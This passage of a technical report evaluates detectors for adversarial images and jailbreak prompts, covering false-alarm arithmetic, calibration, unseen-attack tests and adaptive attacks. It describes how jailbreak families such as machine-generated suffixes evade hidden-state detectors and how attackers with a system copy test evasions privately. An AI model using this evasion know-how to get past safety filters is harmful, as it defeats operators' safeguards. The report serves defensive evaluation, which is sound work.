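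Zhou and colleagues give a smaller example with 1,000 queries. A 5% false-positive rate produces about 50 false alarms, while there are only ten attacks if 1% of queries are adversarial and one if 0.1% are. They conclude that reliable detection needs a false-positive rate well below the share of attacks. Operators seldom know that share, and it can change quickly. If 1% of the million requests were adversarial, the detector with 95% detection and 1% false positives would raise 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, which many operators could accept.

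Published false-alarm rates for prompts are far above 0.0095%. DoubtProbe, the paraphrase-based system, flagged 2.2% of ordinary requests. At that rate, this service would get about 22,000 false alarms a day.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a standard statistical method for limiting the share of flags that are false alarms. It sorts the p-values of m inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. On average, no more than a share α of the flags are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that conformal p-values depend on one another because they are all computed from the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues proved that the average guarantee still holds under this kind of dependence.

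The procedure can't make up for too little calibration data. Suppose the operator in the example wants at most 10% of flagged requests to be false alarms. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, and the procedure flags nothing unless about 10,000 of the million requests have a p-value that low. Only about 1,100 would: roughly 1,000 clean requests that outscore the whole calibration set by chance, and at most 100 attacks. The operator would need around 100,000 calibration inputs, even if every attack outscored every calibration input.

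Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a standard anomaly-detection dataset with 1,000 calibration inputs and a limit of 20%. The procedure found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false. By the same arithmetic, anomalies must have made up at least 0.4% of those data, about 40 times their share in the million-request example.

### What AUROC and F1 hide

Only the highest clean scores matter at such low false-positive rates, while AUROC averages over all of them. If clean and adversarial scores both follow bell curves of the same width, the AUROC determines the detection rate at every threshold:

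d = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − z),

where Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve below a, and z is the threshold in standard deviations above the clean average. A threshold that flags 1% of clean inputs has z = 2.33, and one that flags 0.01% has z = 3.72. The detection rates are:

| AUROC | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% | 33% |
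| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 74% |
| False alarms per million clean inputs | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

In the example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, which would look excellent in most papers on this subject, could catch 33 of the day's 100 attacks while raising about 100 false alarms. Catching 95 attacks with only 95 false alarms would take an AUROC of about 0.99993. These figures assume that scores follow bell curves. Real scores may not, and the difference is likely to make detection worse. A few kinds of clean input with extreme scores, such as photographs of gravel under a frequency detector, barely change the AUROC but force the threshold up.

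F1 is also misleading because it depends on how many attacks the researchers put in the test set. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless inputs has an F1 score of 96.9 if half the inputs are adversarial, but the same detector scores 1.9 if one in 10,000 is.

Choosing the threshold by F1 causes even more clean inputs to be flagged. For the bell curves with an AUROC of 0.99, the threshold with the best F1 score on a balanced test set flags about 5.3% of clean inputs, or 53,000 a day in the example. Mizrahi and colleagues chose their thresholds this way.

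Mizrahi and colleagues report some F1 scores that should be impossible with a freely chosen threshold. Feature squeezing scored 10.2 against AutoAttack on one ImageNet classifier, although flagging every input would have scored 66.7. They tried thresholds at fixed steps, and evidently none of these flagged every input. The 10.2 may come from a detector that flags almost nothing, and a 66.5 in the same table from one that flags almost everything, and neither detector would be useful to an operator.

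### Proving that false alarms are rare

A test with no false alarms only puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent clean inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.01%, this chance falls below 5% when n reaches about 30,000, so an operator needs about that many clean inputs without an alarm to be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.01%. If there is one alarm, the operator needs about 47,000.

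The detector's true false-alarm rate also has to be considerably lower than 0.01% for it to have a good chance of passing. At a true rate of 0.005%, it would raise 1.5 false alarms on average in 30,000 harmless inputs and would have only a 22% chance of raising none.

Most published tests are far smaller. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* used 100 clean images in each test. SAEgis achieved a perfect result in one of them, which is still compatible with a false-positive rate of almost 3%. Even the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 can't establish a rate below 0.03%. The inputs also have to be independent, so 30,000 frames from one video provide much less evidence than 30,000 photographs by different people.

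An operator who already runs a service can easily collect clean inputs, since almost all of the traffic is harmless. Confirming that they are clean is harder, because someone has to review every alarm in the test and decide whether it was false.

### Joining three signals

A spectral score, an embedding distance and a stability test can each catch attacks that the others miss, so a system might flag an input if any of them exceeds its threshold. If each detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, this combination flags at most 3% of clean inputs. The rate is 2.97% if the false alarms are independent and 1% if all three detectors flag exactly the same clean inputs. For real detectors it is probably somewhere in between, since a very grainy photograph may exceed all three thresholds.

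The operator can keep the total share of harmless inputs flagged at or below 1%, however much the detectors overlap, by letting each of the three flag a third of 1%. Under the bell curves with an AUROC of 0.99, this lowers each detector's detection rate from 83% to about 72%. If the detectors miss attacks independently, together they still catch about 98%. If only one of them responds to a given kind of attack, adding the other two lowers the detection rate for that kind from 83% to about 72%.

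A better method calibrates the three scores together. The operator converts each score to a p-value, takes the smallest, and compares it with the smallest p-value for each input in a fresh clean set. This accounts for clean inputs that more than one score would flag, so the threshold is no stricter than it needs to be.

Requiring all three detectors to agree reduces false alarms, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors and a 1% false alarm rate for each detector, all three would flag one harmless input in a million. If a tenth of the harmless inputs that the first detector flags are strange enough to trigger the other two, the rate is one in a thousand. Requiring agreement also misses every attack that leaves even one of the signals undisturbed.

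### Which harmless inputs raise alarms

Some false alarms come from inputs that are hard for the model to classify. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) shows a clean photograph to which a classifier assigned probabilities of 10.85% for lemon and 9.43% for jackfruit. A little smoothing can reverse that order, and a detector that compares the classifier's predictions before and after smoothing will then flag the photograph.

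Such an alarm can still be useful, because the classifier's answer is unreliable whether or not anyone has tampered with the image. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) tested a detector on CIFAR-10-C, a copy of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and other damage at several levels of severity. At every level, the detector's scores differed clearly between images on which the damage harmed the classifier and images on which it didn't. The paper suggests using the detector to measure how harmful a change in the incoming images is. Whether an alarm on a badly blurred photograph counts as false therefore depends on whether the operator is looking for attacks or classification errors.

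Random noise is the shift that researchers have measured most neatly. *A Few Large Shifts* presents a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) sets the thresholds on clean images, then adds harmless noise to new ones:

| Size of the noise | Rate with a 1% target | Rate with a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.93% | 4.77% |
| 8/255 | 1.05% | 4.46% |
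| 32/255 | 12.38% | 17.51% |

Noise as large as a typical perturbation budget did not change the false-positive rates, which suggests that the detector responds to more than the size of a change. Heavier noise, of 32/255, multiplied the 5% rate by 3.5 and the 1% rate by 12. The test left out images whose predicted class changed under the noise, so the rates for all noisy images may be higher.

A shift in clean scores multiplies the false-alarm rate more when the threshold is stricter. If clean scores follow a bell curve and all rise by one standard deviation, a 5% false-alarm rate becomes 26%, a 1% rate becomes 9%, and a 0.01% rate becomes 0.33%. In the last case, an operator who had set the threshold to give 100 false alarms a day would get about 3,300.

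*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) claims that natural damage to images doesn't trigger its detector. When the harmless images had Gaussian noise, which belongs to the same family of damage, the detector had an accuracy of 96.4% and an AUROC of 0.99. If half the test images were attacked, the precision and detection rate imply that it flagged about 3% of the noisy harmless images. That is a good result for noise, but it is little evidence of how the detector handles blur, fog or compression.

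Compression can be much worse than noise, according to *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026). The researchers wanted to catch images altered to fool deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that tell real photographs from generated ones. They altered each image in several ways and recorded how the deepfake detectors' outputs shifted, which gave 24 numbers per image. Attacked images had a characteristic pattern of shifts. The table shows how closely the pattern for harmless images matched it after ordinary processing, measured by cosine similarity:

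| Harmless processing | Similarity to the attack pattern |
|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 70 | 0.964 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.952 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.921 |
| Light blur | 0.765 |
| Stronger blur | 0.674 |

When the researchers ran their detector on a deployment set of 24,404 images, it flagged almost every real photograph with low JPEG quality. They had trained it on attacked images, so examples of attacks did not prevent the problem. They suggest adding compressed images to the training data, and a small trial with 400 compressed real photographs reached an AUROC of 0.952. By the bell-curve calculation, a detector with that AUROC would catch only about half of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

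People who design a detector in a laboratory can easily miss how much harmless images vary, because standard datasets have a uniform history of compression and resizing. Photographs that users upload have passed through different cameras, messaging apps and screenshots. A new phone model changes sensor noise, sharpening and compression at once.

Unfamiliar subjects cause false alarms too. In its worst result with features and a threshold from medical images, SAEgis flagged about a fifth of clean photographs. With features and a threshold from everyday photographs, a single-layer version flagged about 41% of clean medical images when the researchers had selected its features using the SSA-CWA attack, but only about 1% when they had used M-Attack, a difference that an operator could hardly foresee. The target was 2% in both cases. Clean scores can also fall, which leaves the threshold too high,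 so the detector misses attacks without any visible sign of trouble.

Perplexity filters have a similar problem with code, unusual names and languages that the scoring model has rarely seen. The overall rate can hide this. Suppose 90% of a service's prompts are English prose and 10% are code or other languages, and a filter flags 0.1% of the first group and 9% of the second. The overall rate is 0.99%, which meets a 1% target, but prompts in the second group are 90 times as likely to be flagged. Conformal calibration doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee applies only to the traffic as a whole. *A Gentle Introduction* warns that all of the errors may fall on one group while the guarantee still holds.

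### Recalibrating

The simplest remedy for uneven rates is to calibrate each group separately, with one threshold for prose and another for code. The guarantee then holds within every group, if the detector can tell which group an input is in. Each group needs its own clean data, at least 99 inputs for a 1% target and 9,999 for a 0.01% target. That much data may be hard to find for a rare language. The threshold for code will also be higher, so the filter will let through strange strings in code that it would have caught in prose.

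If the mixture of inputs has changed but each kind of input still looks the same, the operator can reweight the old calibration set. Each calibration input gets a weight w, the ratio of how common such inputs are now to how common they were then. The p-value becomes

p(x) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration inputs scoring at least s(x)) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration inputs).

Suppose a calibration set contains 900 daylight photographs and 100 taken at night, but traffic is now split evenly between the two. Each daylight photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and each night photograph gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. If two daylight and eight night photographs exceed the old threshold, the unweighted rate is 1%. The weighted rate is (2 × 0.56 + 8 × 5)/1,000, or 4.1%, so the operator knows to raise the threshold.

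Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the limits of reweighting. It can't correct for kinds of input that the calibration set lacks, such as X-rays when the set contains only daylight photographs. The exact guarantee requires the true weights, but an operator usually has to estimate them by comparing old inputs with new ones. Large weights also make the calibration data less informative, so the 1,000 weighted photographs in the example provide about as much information as 360 unweighted ones. If the new traffic includes many attacks, the estimated weights will favour the calibration inputs that most resemble the attacks.

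An operator can instead collect a fresh calibration set from recent traffic, but it may include unnoticed attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that this contamination usually makes a detector flag fewer clean inputs than intended. If the five highest scores among 1,000 calibration inputs belong to undetected attacks, the threshold, which is the 991st smallest score, is the fifth highest clean score, and the detector flags about 0.5% of clean inputs instead of 1%. The higher threshold also lets more attacks through. If the attacks score lower than clean inputs, contamination raises the false-positive rate instead.

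The operator also has to notice when recalibration is due. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a way to detect this with a running product called a conformal martingale. It starts at 1, and each new input multiplies it by 0.5/√p, where p is the input's p-value. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. As long as the traffic resembles the calibration set, the expected factor is exactly 1, and the chance that the product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row would take it from 1 to 125, past a warning threshold of 100. The 1% bound is only approximate when all the p-values come from one fixed calibration set.

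A rise in the number of flagged inputs can come from a new camera or a burst of attacks. Someone has to inspect the inputs before recalibrating the detector, because recalibrating on attacks may make it accept them.

### What happens after an alarm

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on how much harm each one does. If the service in the example refuses every flagged request, a 1% false-positive rate means it turns away 9,999 harmless requests a day to stop 95 attacks. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 105 times as much harm as refusing a harmless request. An attack might do that much harm if the system controls laboratory equipment, but clearly not if it identifies dogs in photographs.

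Human review is easier on users but labor-intensive. At one minute per alarm, the 10,094 alarms would take about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. These reviewers would find a real attack in fewer than one alarm in a hundred, so they would probably stop looking carefully.

A second, slower detector can check the alarms first. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and confirmed 90% of the true ones, about 100 false and 86 true alarms would remain. The operator has to measure those rates on inputs that the first detector has flagged. These are the blurred, compressed and oddly worded inputs that confuse detectors in general, and a check that clears 99% of ordinary traffic may clear only 80% of them, leaving 2,000 false alarms. The second detector can use more computation per input because it runs on only 1% of the traffic. Defences applied only to flagged inputs can also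 use more computation, and they can tolerate a false-alarm rate near 10% if they do little damage to clean images.

Logging is the least disruptive response, because a false alarm affects nobody until someone acts on it. It doesn't stop the attack that raised the alarm, but it can help the operator find an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each account sends 100 requests a day and the operator investigates any account with five or more alarms. At a 1% false-positive rate, if false alarms were independent, about 34 of 10,000 harmless accounts would be investigated each day, which one person could handle. But a user's false alarms are rarely independent. Someone who writes in a language that the detector tends to flag may trigger five or more alarms every day, and the operator would keep investigating the same harmless people.

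## Do the detectors catch new attacks, and attackers who know about them?

An attack can be new to a detector because nobody had used it before, or because someone designed it to evade that detector. Researchers test the first case with attacks that played no part in building the detector, and the second by attacking the detector itself. Some detectors do well in the first test but catch almost no attacks in the second.

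### Leaving one attack out

The usual test for new attacks is leave-one-attack-out. Researchers fit the detector on all but one of several attacks, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each attack. An unsupervised detector isn't fitted on attacks, but researchers should still choose its layers, noise levels and threshold without using the attack they test it on.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, which detects prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers trained it on three of four attack families at a time and tested it on the fourth. AdvGuard caught at least 99.9% of the attacks in each test and flagged none of the roughly 1,000 harmless prompts. However, those harmless prompts came from the same pool as the ones used for training, so the detector may only have learned to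 recognise that pool.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much such shortcuts can matter. The benchmark combines 18 datasets of jailbreaks, openly harmful requests, harmless prompts, and instructions hidden in emails or other data that a model reads. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of four language models. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one dataset at a time for testing. If the scores follow bell curves, that drop would lower the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 92% to 34%. Across the four models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

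Another classifier identified a sample's source dataset 96.6% of the time. Most of the datasets are either entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so the source often reveals whether a sample is harmful. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the samples, but none closed the gap.

Leaving one type of attack out of the training data can also be a harder test for some types than for others. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a text classifier this way. Character role-play was the most common jailbreak, so leaving it out left the least training data. Three other types belonged to a group called privilege escalation, so leaving out one of them still left two closely related types to train on.

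### Close relatives of PGD

Tests on images often have the same problem, since many attacks are variants of FGSM. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) tested a detector on FGSM, six variants including PGD and BIM, and an attack called TIPIM. After training on FGSM alone, the detector averaged 99.8% accuracy on the other gradient-based attacks. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for clean and attacked images, was about 99 for those attacks but only 84 for TIPIM. Testing on all seven related attacks therefore provided little more evidence than testing on one would have.

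When a detector is tested on an attack closely related to the one used to tune it, a failure is more informative than a pass. For example, the Mahalanobis detector whose layer weights were apparently tuned on FGSM did worse than guessing against PGD on one classifier.

Having many tests can also make them seem more varied than they are. Yang and colleagues report 16 pairings of training and test attacks for FeatureLens, using FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet. With four attacks, there are only 12 pairings in which the training and test attacks differ. The other four are probably tests on a mixed set, which may include the training attack. Two of the 12 pair FGSM with PGD, which are closely related attacks.

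A fair set of unseen attacks would include different limits on the perturbation, such as the largest change to any pixel, the total distance from the original, or the area of a patch. It would also include attackers who can follow the classifier's gradients and attackers who see only its answers. *NeuroTrace* trains on attacks from one of these two groups and tests on attacks from the other, in both directions. Its researchers also trained a detector on a mixture of all their attacks, but don't call that version attack-agnostic. The harmless inputs should also come from unfamiliar sources, and the detector's threshold should be fixed in advance. Results should be reported separately for each attack, because an average can hide an attack that always evades the detector.

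### Twelve families of jailbreaks

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this standard. It tests language-model detectors against 12 families of published jailbreaks on four open models. The attacks add strange suffixes, translate requests into Zulu, split them into parts, or have another language model rewrite them. Several families are related, including three versions of the same persuasive rewriting, so there are perhaps eight different methods.

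The comparison includes MTK, which follows a prompt's neighbours through the layers of the model, and a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the hidden states of one layer. Both use the same 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful prompts, and neither uses jailbreaks. MTK learns what is normal from harmless prompts, while the probe learns a boundary between the two groups. A third detector measures perplexity in short windows of text. The researchers set the thresholds using prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives the average detection rate over the 12 families, at target false-positive rates of 1% and 5%:

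| Model | MTK, 1% | Probe, 1% | Perplexity, 1% | MTK, 5% | Probe, 5% | Perplexity, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13% | 36% | 17% | 57% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama-3 | 17% | 42% | 16% | 74% | 68% | 23% |
| Mistral | 16% | 29% | 12% | 61% | 51% | 21% |
| Vicuna | 37% | 19% | 9% | 55% | 40% | 12% |

MTK did better than the probe on three of the four models at 5%, but worse on three of the four at 1%. Neither is clearly better against unseen jailbreaks, and at 1% both missed most of them. On Llama-3, MTK caught only 17% of attacks at 1%, despite an average AUROC of 0.962.

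Perplexity had the lowest average in most of these comparisons, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught every prompt from the SAA family on three of the models. MTK and the probe caught almost none of them. SAA adds a machine-generated suffix that makes the text look odd but evidently disguises the request in the model's internal representations. In a larger set of SAA-style prompts on Llama-3, removing the suffix raised MTK's detection rate from 0.7% to 96.9% at the 5% false-positive target. These results give operators a good reason to use both kinds of signal.

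A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of SAA prompts with a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% with one that flagged 7.6%. The original SAA prompts all contain the same request, so their scores are probably very close together, and a small shift in the threshold would then flag or miss nearly all of them.

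These results also qualify the earlier ones for MTK. With a threshold set on curated instructions, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 but flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users, against a target of 5%. Recalibrating the threshold on real users' prompts lowered the detection rate to 57%. Attack results may also have influenced the choice of MTK's published random seed, which determines, among other things, which reference prompts it uses. Out of about 50 seeds, the published one ranked first by average AUROC on three models and second on the other. Tehabsim and colleagues don't infer how MTK's developers chose the seeds, but arbitrary choices would very rarely rank that high.

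### What a few examples change

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested adding examples of an attack to MTK's reference prompts, replacing 200 of the openly harmful prompts with prompts in the style of SAA. At the 5% target on Llama-3, the detection rate for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 44% to 32%, and the average for the other families fell from 47% to under 10%. Adding examples of a known attack can therefore weaken a detector against attacks it has no examples of.

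Attack examples help most when an attack closely resembles ordinary inputs. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* tested a detector on jailbreaks designed to look harmless. The detector's accuracy was 11.2% without any attack examples, and fewer than ten examples from each cluster of similar attacks were enough to correct this.

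Openly harmful prompts may be a partial substitute for examples of jailbreaks. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained a detector on such prompts and tested it on six jailbreak methods it had not seen. The average AUROC was between 0.97 and 0.98 on three models, and replacing the harmful prompts with a different collection hardly changed it. But the MTK results show that an AUROC this high doesn't guarantee a useful detection rate at 1% false positives.

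### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

None of these tests involves an attacker who knows the detector. Tramèr points out that independent tests with such attackers have broken many published detectors. He also proved a theorem that helps people judge a detector's claimed robustness before anyone tries to break it.

Let f be a classifier that can reject an input instead of naming a class, and let d be a measure of distance between inputs. For a clean input x with correct class y, f is robust with detection at distance ε if

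f(x) = y, and f(x̂) is either y or a rejection for every x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε.

Robust accuracy with detection is the share of clean inputs for which this holds. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, so f can't score well by rejecting everything. An ordinary classifier g, which can't reject inputs, is robust on x at distance ε if g(x̂) = y for every x̂ within that distance of x.

The theorem states that anyone who has f can construct a classifier g whose robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as f's robust accuracy with detection at ε. Given an input x̂, g works as follows:

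1. Run f on x̂. If f names a class, return that class.
2. If f rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f accepts, and return the class f gives it.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To prove this, take a clean input x on which f is robust at distance ε, and suppose an attacker moves it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If f accepts x̂, it must name the correct class, because x̂ is within ε of x. If f rejects x̂, the search can't fail, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts it. The search may find some other accepted input x′ instead, but

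d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so f must give x′ the correct class too. In every case g returns y.

For example, suppose inputs are points on a line, a clean cat image is at 0, and ε is 8. The detector labels points up to 3 "cat", rejects points past 3 up to and including 8, and may label points beyond 8 "dog". An attacker moves the image to 4, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, where every accepted point is labeled "cat", so it labels the image "cat".

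If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move by up to 4 brightness levels in either direction, each value has nine possible settings, so this classifier would have to search about 10^2931 images. Checking them all is impossible, and a faster search might miss the accepted images.

The theorem also works in reverse: a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2 of it, and it is just as slow. Apart from computing time, detecting attacks is therefore as hard as classifying them correctly at half the distance.

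### What fourteen detectors claimed

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with an imaginary detector for CIFAR-10 that has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. By the theorem, this detector implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known without extra training data had about 79%. Tramèr argues that researchers should be as sceptical of the detector as they would be of such a classifier, even though detection seems easier than classification.

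The claim is surprising even though the implied classifier is slow. The theorem's construction needs no additional data, and nobody knows how to use extra computation to build a much more robust classifier from the same data. Robust classifiers seem to be limited mainly by data, since adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated

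robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean inputs).

One 2021 detector for CIFAR-10 had a false-positive rate of 20% and missed 19% of attacks within an L2 distance of 4.0. It was used with a classifier that had 5% error on clean inputs. These three error rates sum to 44%, which implies that a classifier could reach at least 56% robust accuracy at half that distance, but the best one Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

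For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier more robust than the best available. Half of the 14 appear earlier in this report's discussion of the three signals:

| Detector | Dataset and limit ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | ImageNet, L∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Kernel density and dropout | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
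| LID | MNIST, L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Noise and step-counting | ImageNet, L∞ 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

The log-odds test is one of the two exceptions. A few of the 12 exceed the best classifier only slightly, such as 7% compared with 5%, although the claims are lower bounds. Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of the worst case. The apparent large gains are probably due to tests that didn't include the strongest attacks.

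Results for detectors with a mathematical guarantee closely match the theorem. One detector has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, while a comparable classifier has 39% at 4/255. Doubling both distances lowers the detector's accuracy to 32% and the classifier's to 33%.

The best classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* page lists a 2023 model with 71.1% robust accuracy, up from 66.1% for a 2021 model. The list stops at 2023, so the current record may be higher. If the best result at 4/255 has also risen by five points, it is now about 84%, and a detector with 90% at 8/255 would still imply a considerable advance.

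### Where the theorem does not apply

The theorem concerns the worst input within a given distance. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks people use doesn't imply a robust classifier, because it may miss many attacks that nobody has tried. Good results on unseen attacks are therefore consistent with the theorem, as long as researchers don't present them as proof of robustness against every attack.

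It also concerns decisions about single inputs, while a window test such as USAD makes one decision about many inputs. Treating 50 images as one long input doesn't help much, because the classifier would have to classify all 50 correctly before the attack. With 93% accuracy on independent images, that would happen in fewer than 3% of windows.

The proof also requires a true distance, in which two steps of ε/2 never take an input further than ε. The number of replaced words is such a distance, so a detector robust to ten replaced words would imply a classifier robust to five. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels changed, doesn't meet this condition. A jailbreak written from scratch has no original to measure a distance from. Detecting patches and jailbreaks of this kind may be just as hard, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

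### Raising the attacker's cost

Detection can still be worthwhile if it makes attacks harder, even if it doesn't prevent them all. An attacker who has to fool both the classifier and the detector with the same small perturbation has less freedom than one who has to fool only the classifier. The USAD paper, for instance, found that hiding both the spread of the embeddings and their response to noise was harder than hiding either one.

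*Learning to Verify* reports unusually detailed results for single images. Its detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, the researchers create images that fool the classifier, and try to make them fool the current verifier too. The verifier learns to assign these images their original class. An image's anomaly score is 1 minus the probability that the verifier assigns to the class the classifier chose. The detector is supervised because it trains on PGD attacks, but the researchers set its threshold using only clean images.

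The researchers then attacked each detector through its own score, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The target was a 5% false-positive rate:

| Detector | AUROC | Attacks that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 0.79 | 57% |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.03 | 99% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 0.01 | 100% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 0.03 | 98% |

An AUROC near zero means that the attacked images looked more normal to the detector than almost all the clean ones. A verifier trained without these attacks did no better, with an AUROC of 0.01 against 0.82 for the full version in the same comparison. The full version's robustness therefore came from training against attackers who knew about it, which an unsupervised detector doesn't do.

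The verifier's results are modest enough to be believable. By Tramèr's formula, they imply at least 30% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255, well below what robust classifiers achieve at half that distance. The 71.1% classifier does much better at the full 8/255 without a detector, although its network is far larger.

In these results, testing on some new attacks also added little. The verifier's AUROC was 0.79 against PGD and against two attacks it had not trained on, the AutoAttack-based attack and an improved version of PGD. Against a Carlini-Wagner attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, about 96% of attacks passed on CIFAR-10 but only 38% on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs.

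Image size may explain that difference. Changing every value in a 32 × 32 colour image by 8/255 moves it an L2 distance of 1.7, so the limit of 3.0 allowed larger attacks than any the verifier had trained on. For a 96 × 96 image, the usual size in STL-10, the same change gives a distance of 5.2, so the limit of 3.0 was comparatively strict.

The verifier does more to expose attackers who make repeated attempts on the real service than to stop those who have a copy of the whole system. An attacker with a copy can test images privately and send only those that pass. Since 57% pass, finding each one takes fewer than two tries on average. An attacker without a copy has to try images on the real service, where each failure raises an alarm. If each attempt independently had a 57% chance of passing, only about 6% of these attackers would get five images through in a row.

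For jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues measure evasion by multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of attacks that the detector misses. They use this measure to evaluate MTK, including against a version of GCG adapted to MTK. The product can mislead if the detector flags successful and failed attacks at different rates. Suppose half of 100 attacks succeed, and the detector flags all of the failures but none of the successes. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, but 50% of the attacks both succeeded and escaped detection. Directly counting the attacks that do both avoids this error.

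### Detectors need robustness too

Attackers can also target a detector directly when there is no wrong class to aim for. Out-of-distribution detectors flag kinds of input that the classifier never trained on, such as a photograph of a bicycle given to an animal classifier. Mirzaei and Mathis (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, treated CIFAR-10 images as familiar and CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar. They used 1,000 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255, to raise the scores of familiar images and lower those of unfamiliar ones. An attacker might want to do either, because higher scores on familiar images cause false alarms, which can disrupt a service, and lower scores on unfamiliar images help them avoid detection.

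The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance on an ordinary classifier fell from 0.885 before the attack to 0.043 after it. On a classifier trained to resist attacks (adversarial training), it fell less, from 0.814 to 0.256, but the detector still ranked most of the attacked images the wrong way round.

Mirzaei and Mathis designed their own detector, AROS, to be harder to push around. They start with an adversarially trained classifier and fit a bell-shaped cloud to the embeddings of each class. They then generate artificial embeddings in the sparse outer regions of these clouds to stand in for unfamiliar inputs, so they need no real examples of them. The next layer moves each embedding z step by step according to

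dz/dt = h(z),

where h is a learned function. Training encourages familiar and artificial embeddings to settle at separate stable points, where h(z) is zero and small displacements die away. If an attack moves an embedding only a little, it should drift back to the point where it would have settled anyway.

AROS's AUROC fell only from 0.882 to 0.801 under the PGD attack, and to 0.764 under an adaptive version of AutoAttack. AROS's developers ran these tests themselves, and stronger attacks may exist. The error rates are also high. At a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, AROS misclassified 39% of the other without an attack and 45% under PGD.

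Much of AROS's robustness came from its underlying classifier. When Mirzaei and Mathis replaced that classifier with an ordinarily trained one and kept the rest of the method, the AUROC under attack fell to 0.567, only slightly better than guessing.
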